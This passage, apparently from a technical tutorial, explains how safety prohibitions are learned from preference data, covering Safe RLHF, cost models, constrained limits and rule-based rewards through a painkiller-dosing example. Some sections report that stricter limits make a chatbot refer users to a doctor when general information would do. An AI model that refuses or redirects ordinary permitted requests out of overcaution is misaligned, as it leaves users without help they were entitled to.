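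Suppose a developer finds the principle "avoid doses" in the painkiller labels. Annotators may be following the house rule, or they may think people shouldn't choose their own doses. Or perhaps answers with doses usually come with long lists of warnings, which annotators find tedious. Two experiments would distinguish these explanations:

| Reason for avoiding doses | If the company lifts the rule | If it shortens the warnings but keeps the doses |
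|---|---|---|
| House rule | Annotators start choosing doses | They still avoid doses |
| Dislike of long warnings | They still avoid doses | They start choosing doses |
| Belief that people shouldn't choose their own doses | They still avoid doses | They still avoid doses |

If several reasons apply at once, each change would have only a partial effect. A list of principles helps the developer choose which experiments to run. Without one, the developer might never think to rewrite the warnings.

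### Changing the labels

Movva and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a reward model instead of people. They trained it on Chatbot Arena's labels and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its scores on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

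This shows that the feature identifies labels that matter in training, whatever led people to give them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the original labels and how much from adding 1,000 labels that favour refusals. Deleting the comparisons instead of reversing them would have helped to separate these effects.

Swapping the labels also changed the ranking of chatbots. When the researchers recalculated the Elo ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

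A developer may have good reason to make such a change, but the new labels aren't evidence of what voters wanted. In effect, the researchers imposed a label rule after people had voted. If they published the relabelled data without noting the change, the next developer to look for principles in it would underestimate how hostile Chatbot Arena's users were to refusals.

### Letting people correct the inferences

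Annotators know things about their choices that the labels don't contain. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which option they preferred and which features mattered to the choice. If someone picks one of two mushrooms for its colour and shape, the method treats weight as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates extra training comparisons in which the mushrooms swap weights but the label stays the same. Reward models learned from fewer comparisons this way, and people in a user study didn't find the extra questions significantly more work. An annotator who named the dose as the reason for rejecting A would help rule out the warnings, but the developer would still have to ask whether the objection was the annotator's own.

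*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) goes further by showing people what a model has inferred and letting them edit it. For many pairs of options, a language model first writes reasons for choosing each one, then condenses these reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The method then works out how each dimension corresponds to the numbers that represent an option. After each choice, people saw what the model would infer about three dimensions. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-point scale, which for films ran from wanting to skip something to loving it.

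The model then finds the weights that minimise this total:

loss on the choices + (λ/2) × (size of the weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the weights the person stated)²

Here λ discourages large weights, and μ sets how strongly the person's edits count.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two pre-registered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. Using ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones raised accuracy on choices the model hadn't seen by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Edits had smaller and less consistent effects:

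| Kind of edit | Further gain for dilemmas | Further gain for films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | 4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change it on a five-point scale | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

In every case, people preferred the summary of their tastes that took account of their edits, even for films in the keep-or-remove group, where the edits hadn't improved the predictions. People's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it explains their choices. They may approve of it because it describes the person they would like to be, which is interesting to someone studying values but could mislead someone trying to predict behaviour.

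The researchers also derived dimensions for chatbot answers, but these captured only 6% of the variation, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. The researchers didn't test these dimensions with people, so it is unclear how well the method would work for ordinary preference labelling.

When annotators are bound by a house rule, editing the inferences would at least give them a way to object. After a few labels, the painkiller annotator might see the inference that they dislike answers that state a dose. Removing it would pull the weight towards zero, which is still too low for someone who likes such answers. They could use the five-point scale to say that they like these answers.

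But the formula would still treat every label made under the rule as a free choice. The loss on the choices grows with each new label while the weight of the edits stays fixed, so with enough labels the model would return to inferring a dislike. In the experiments, models with and without edits also became more alike as choices accumulated. Letting choices outweigh edits is sensible when the choices are free, because people's actions gradually correct what they say about themselves. When a rule governs the choices, the developer should store the edits separately and ask annotators what they would choose if the rule didn't apply.

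## Can prohibitions be learned separately from everything else people want?

When annotators follow the house rule, an ordinary reward model gives answer A a single score that combines the ban on doses with their liking for information. Some developers train a second model, called a cost model, to measure how far an answer breaks a prohibition. Others write the prohibition down and apply it themselves. Either way, they first have to decide whether a large enough benefit can justify breaking it.

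### A penalty and a limit

The house rule in the painkiller example has mostly been a penalty of 3, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Suppose a hiker two days' walk from a doctor asks the question, and the annotator values A at 6 instead of 2. After the penalty, A scores 3, so it beats B 88% of the time. If the rule were a limit, A would never win, however badly the hiker needed the dose.

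A large penalty is hard to distinguish from a limit using labels alone. With a penalty of 10, annotators would choose A over B only 0.7% of the time, even for the hiker. To find out whether they would ever make an exception, the organiser would have to show them cases where the dose mattered even more.

Treating the ban as a limit means the hiker isn't told a dose, which could do more harm than stating one. If the ban is a penalty instead, it fails whenever the reward model overrates A by enough to outweigh the penalty.

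### Labelling help and harm separately

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later work builds on. The method splits the labelling into separate questions and trains a model on each set of labels.

Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including self-harm, drug abuse and financial crime. The workers then compared answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

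The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and from the safe or unsafe verdicts, using this loss:

loss = −log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × c₁) − log σ(s₂ × c₂)

Here c is an answer's cost, the subscripts refer to the two answers, and s is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual logistic loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues describe each verdict as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the cost is zero. The verdicts therefore set the zero point, which comparisons between the two answers can't do alone.

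If 88% of annotators marked A unsafe, 27% marked B unsafe and 5% marked C unsafe, the costs would be about 2, −1 and −3. These costs would also fit the comparisons only if annotators judged A more harmful than B 95% of the time.

The cost model learns a prohibition that the researchers largely defined. They wrote the categories, kept only 70 of about 200 candidate workers after a test that required 90% agreement with their own answers, and rejected batches that scored below 90% in spot checks. This suits a developer who wants to enforce a policy, but it makes the model's scores weak evidence of what the workers themselves considered harmful. The helpfulness labels are better evidence of the workers' own judgement, if the workers managed to ignore harm when assigning them. Early consultations suggested that workers might struggle to separate helpfulness from harm, so the researchers wrote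 a guide to the difference.

### Setting the limit

Dai and colleagues started from a strict limit, under which no answer may cost more than zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every answer a model might write, so they limited the average instead:

maximise: average reward

subject to: average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d. A larger d demands a lower average cost and so leaves a wider safety margin. To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues combine both lines into one expression, known as the Lagrangian:

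average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

Training adjusts the language model to make this expression as large as possible, while a separate update adjusts the multiplier λ, which can't fall below zero, to make it as small as possible. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harmful answers lose more of their reward. When the average cost is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The update is:

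log(new λ) = log(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost + d)

In the first round, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and d was 0. One update would raise λ to about 1.02 if the average cost were 2, or lower it to about 0.98 if the average cost were −2. The training program estimates the average cost from recent answers, so λ changes as the model does.

This table gives the resulting mix of painkiller answers under each treatment, using the costs above, the same starting model as before and β at 1:

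| Treatment of the prohibition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Penalty of 3 on A | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| Average cost at most 0 | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| Average cost at most −1 | 25% | 38% | 37% |
| No answer may cost more than 0 | 0% | 73% | 27% |

In the third row, almost half the answers state a dose, yet the model stays within its limit because the referrals to a doctor are safe enough to offset the doses. Tightening the limit to −1 reduces the share of answers that state a dose to a quarter, but also makes the chatbot refer more people to a doctor when it could have given them general information.

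Averaging also lets the model offset higher-cost answers to some users with lower-cost answers to others. Suppose a tenth of the questions come from hikers and the limit on the average cost is 0. Then λ would settle at about 0.28, and the chatbot would state a dose in 97% of its answers to hikers and 42% of its answers to everyone else. Once λ has settled, it works as a fixed penalty, set by the algorithm to meet the overall limit. In the ideal case, a developer who used that penalty from the start would have trained the same chatbot.

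### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model that followed instructions but had little safety training. They collected new answers and labels in each round, and from the second round researchers also wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the project's own test prompts.

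The final model was also more helpful. Its Elo rating from human judges rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains mean it would be preferred to the original model about 89% and 80% of the time. When GPT-4 judged, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. The researchers couldn't correct this by changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training, because the annotators had already weighed one against the other when choosing each label.

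The evidence for a moving multiplier is less clear. Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed penalties, with weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one aim to the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations. The experiment doesn't show whether changing the weight during training helped the model learn or whether the best fixed weight lay between the ones they tried.

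Safe RLHF also has practical drawbacks. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts DPO to the same problem to reduce the memory and computing needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a language model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. That would suit a company that expects to change its rules, since it wouldn't have to retrain the model each time.

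### Testing the limit and looking beyond the average

A model can meet its safety limit during training by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore tests each model on data held back from training and releases it only if it probably satisfies the limit.

Suppose a painkiller chatbot has an average cost of −0.1 on 400 held-back prompts, and individual costs have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is then 0.1, so the average over all prompts could plausibly be as high as 0.06, and the chatbot fails a test that requires 95% confidence that this average is at most zero. It would pass with the same average on 1,600 prompts. The paper reports that its models were both more helpful and less harmful than those from Safe RLHF, which offers no such guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the costs that the cost model assigns,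 so it offers no protection if those costs are a poor measure of harm.

A low average harm score can also hide rare but very harmful answers. One chatbot's answers might all score −1, while another's might score −2 in 95% of cases and 18 in the rest. Both average −1, but most companies would much rather release the first.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs with that of a reference model, usually the one from before the reinforcement learning. They line up each model's answers from cheapest to most expensive. If the new model's cost is at or below the reference's at every point in the line, it has a lower risk of exceeding any given cost. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Full dominance is difficult to train for directly, so the method uses this condition:

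average over all points of max(reference cost − new cost, 0) ≥ κ

The developer sets κ, the required improvement, and can give extra weight to the most harmful responses. Chittepu and colleagues report that their models were less harmful than models trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful. Their models also did better on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, according to the same report.

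However, the condition counts only the points where the new model improves. If every answer from the reference model had a cost of 0, the second chatbot above would score 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and could pass, even though 5% of its answers had become far worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove dominance. Extra weight on the high-cost end wouldn't help here, because the formula counts any worsening as zero.

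### Ranking costs doesn't fix their average

All these methods treat the size of a cost as meaningful. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that comparisons are a poor way to estimate it. A cost model can rank every outcome correctly and put each on the right side of zero, yet get the average cost wrong.

If a new answer, F, recommends a fatal dose, everyone marks it unsafe and judges it worse than A. As with an absolute rule, unanimous labels show only that the gap is large, so F's fitted cost depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. Dai and colleagues added such a penalty from their second round.

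Suppose the cost model gives F a cost of 5 when its true cost is 100. If a chatbot gives F in 2% of its answers and its other answers cost −1 each, its average cost appears to be −0.88 but is actually 1.02. The developer would conclude that the chatbot was within a limit of zero when it was well above it.

Li and colleagues expect this error to occur often in robotics, because one accident, such as hitting an obstacle, often leads to more danger moments later. As a result, a few runs have enormous costs. They argue that the standard cost model assumes too symmetric a distribution to capture this long tail.

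Li and colleagues fix this by adding a "dead zone" above the boundary. In the loss for an outcome marked unsafe, they replace c with c − δ, so training pushes the outcome's cost above δ instead of just above zero. With δ at 1, the safety verdicts alone would raise A's cost from 2 to about 2.9 and B's from −1 to about −0.8. They prove that, from the same starting point and learning rate, their loss gives every unsafe outcome a higher cost at each stage of training than the standard loss does. They also add a term that rewards variation in the costs, to give the robot a clearer signal to learn from.

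They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. Three had speed limits and three required the robot to avoid obstacles. The simulator supplied the true cost of each run:

| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | Standard cost model | With a dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
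| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The standard cost model, adapted from Safe RLHF, exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks. In HalfCheetah, the excess was small compared with the variation between runs, but it reached 20–35% in the obstacle tasks. The new method stayed within every limit but usually earned somewhat less reward. On Push, it earned 3.20, compared with 4.09 for the standard cost model.

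But the repair doesn't recover the missing information. In the ablation tests, a δ of 1 worked best, while 0.1 changed little and 2 made the robots too cautious. The researchers could tell because they could compare the results with the true costs. The method also adjusts δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share that people mark as unsafe, but this share would be the same whether the unsafe runs had a cost of 5 or 100.

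In a small language experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Safe RLHF's data, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Their method had win rates of 82.1% for harmlessness and 80.7% for helpfulness, compared with 76.5% and 79.4% for Safe RLHF. These results are encouraging, but they can't show whether the average cost was right, because nobody knows an answer's true cost. The method also assumes that feedback contains no mistakes or inconsistencies, but preference labels often contain both.

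### Inferring a penalty when the reward is known

All the methods above rely on separate safety labels. An older line of research tries to infer prohibitions from ordinary comparisons, where they are mixed with everything else people want. This requires a further assumption about the people making the comparisons.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) assumes that the ordinary reward is already known. For example, a robot might earn points for approaching a target and lose some for each step. An expert sorts recorded runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the method treats each run as preferred to any run from a worse group. It then looks for penalties that would explain why some runs with a high ordinary reward were placed in a worse group than that reward would suggest.

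Each feature of the environment has a switch, which shows whether entering that kind of state breaks a constraint, and a weight, which sets the size of the penalty. At each step, the program flips one switch or changes one weight at random. It keeps the change if the expert's groups become more probable under the Bradley-Terry formula, and occasionally even if they don't, to avoid getting stuck. After many steps, it reports the most probable combination of switches and weights.

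The expert can also specify the relative sizes of the gaps between groups, for example that the gap between very bad and bad runs is four times the gap between bad and good ones. The method adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to reproduce these ratios. The ratios address the weakness that Li and colleagues later described, because they come from the expert's judgement of severity rather than from the ranking.

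In one test, a point moved across a plane with two forbidden regions, whose true penalties were 10 and 100. With 60 runs in each group, the program correctly identified both constraints, and its estimates of the penalties improved when it was given the ratio of the gaps. In two other simulations, the program had to locate a boundary that a running robot shouldn't cross. Its mean squared errors were 0.07 and 0.20, compared with about 70 and 103 for a rival method. However, Papadimitriou and Brown gave their method 100 good and 100 bad runs, while the rival was given 200 runs that all counted as good, even though some of them crossed the boundary.

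For the painkiller labels, if the company knew that the annotator's ordinary reward was 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, it could easily find the penalty of 3 by subtracting those values from the scores fitted under the rule. But the annotator's values are what someone studying preference data wants to learn, and the company usually knows its own rule already.

### Finding what a crowd avoids

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume neither a known reward nor separate safety labels. They assume that people have different aims but share the same prohibition, so that each person's reward has two parts:

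reward = what this person wants + shared penalty, which is −K for anything unsafe and 0 otherwise

If the penalty K is more than twice the largest reward anyone's own aims could produce over a whole run, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, because no benefit can outweigh the penalty. For single answers with values between −2 and 2, a penalty above 4 is enough. Lin and Brown prove that when K is large enough, even a single reward model trained on everyone's labels would rank every safe run above every unsafe one.

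That reward model would also learn the majority's other tastes. As with the pooled painkiller labels, it ranks options by Borda count, so with three options and no random choices, a group that supplied more than two thirds of the labels would decide the whole ranking. A developer who used the reward model to make a new task safer would also pull the system towards what that group wanted.

Lin and Brown avoid this by combining behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network converts each person's comparisons into a code for their tastes. For each code, the method trains a policy to behave as someone with those tastes would like. On a new task, a second policy chooses among these behaviours using only that task's reward. Since everyone avoids unsafe behaviour, none of the available behaviours should include it.

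They tested this on six simulated control tasks. In these averages, a reward of 1 is what a system achieved when it knew the true safety reward, and a cost of 1 is what a system incurred when it ignored safety:

| Method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Add one reward model trained on everyone's labels | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Add a reward model trained on separate safety labels | 1.04 | 0.01 |
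| Combine behaviours (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |

Combining behaviours worked almost as well as using separate safety labels, so it is mainly useful when nobody collected such labels. It was also more robust when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. Randomly reversing some labels made it less safe.

The researchers calculated the preferences in these tests from known rewards rather than collecting them from people. The language experiment was a toy version with one question, three kinds of answer and two simulated users. The system chose from ready-made answers and never chose a harmful one. Its task reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for a system that ignored safety.

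Assuming that annotators share a prohibition is especially risky when they are bound by rules. If the painkiller company forbade every annotator to favour doses, avoiding doses would look like something they all agreed on. The method would find the ban and enforce it reliably, but it would treat the company's instruction as the annotators' consensus. If the ban covered only half the annotators, it would instead look like one group's preference.

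The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it needs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Separate comparisons for help and harm, and a safety verdict on each answer | Answers from a 7-billion-parameter chatbot |
| Dead zone | Comparisons by cost, safety verdicts and consistent feedback | Simulated robots and driving, with a small language test |
| Bayesian inference | The ordinary reward, grouped runs and the relative gaps between groups | Simulated point, robot arm and running robots |
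| Crowd preferences | Labels sorted by person, a shared prohibition and a reward for the new task | Simulated control tasks and a toy language task |

Methods that work in simulated control may not work for language. A simulator defines exactly when a robot enters a forbidden region, so researchers can measure every violation. But people disagree about whether "one or two tablets" states a dose, and they may change their verdict after seeing the rule. A chatbot can also break a prohibition in countless wordings, while these simulations involve a few regions or speed limits.

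### Writing the prohibition down

A company that knows its own rule doesn't need to infer it from annotators' preferences. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI puts written rules directly into training. They point out that annotators without precise safety instructions may produce labels that make a model overcautious or judgemental, and that changing a policy can require expensive relabelling.

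OpenAI's method breaks a policy into simple statements about an answer, such as whether it contains judgemental language, insults the user or refers to a safety policy. Each kind of request has its own list of features an answer should have or avoid. A language model, given a few worked examples, checks the statements against each answer. A fitted linear model then combines the results into a reward for reinforcement learning, as described in *AutoRule* (2025).

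Mu and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.1 for rule-based rewards, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. The score is high only if a model is both safe and useful. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used the method since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* presents needing fewer human labels as a main advantage.

For DeepMind's Sparrow, an earlier chatbot that *AutoRule* also describes, researchers wrote the rules, human raters marked violations, and a separate model learned to predict those violations. Safe RLHF tested a similar approach, using a safety classifier's output as the cost. This reduced harm much less than a cost model that was also trained on comparisons between answers. Yes-or-no labels provide little guidance during training about which of two unsafe answers is worse.

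A developer who writes a rule down must still decide whether to treat it as a penalty or a limit. If the developer subtracts 3 from the reward of any answer that states a dose, the chatbot will still state one 9% of the time. To impose a limit, the developer could use a checker to discard every such answer and have the chatbot try again, but the checker would have to be very accurate. If it missed one dose in 20, and the chatbot had been trained without the rule, 9% of the answers that reached users would still contain a dose, the same as with the penalty.

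Some developers use written rules to generate preference labels. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) scores answers against a selection of rules, averages the scores and trains a reward model on the resulting comparisons. This puts the rules back inside the reward model, where they are hard to remove. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) also labels comparisons by rule, but stores the reasoning behind each label. A program checks that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case, and lists the combinations of features that no rule covers. Anyone who later receives the data can see which rule produced each label.

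For learning about values, the main advantage of keeping a rule outside the reward model is that annotators no longer have to follow it when they compare A with B. The reward model can then learn that they value A at 2. Applying the written rule lowers A's share to 9%, and dropping the rule restores it to 67% without new labels.

This works only if the annotators ignore the rule. If they keep avoiding doses out of habit, the reward model will learn a score of −1 for A and the written rule will subtract another 3, leaving A with 0.5% of the answers. When the company later drops the rule, A's share will rise only to 9%, and the company may conclude that people never wanted doses.
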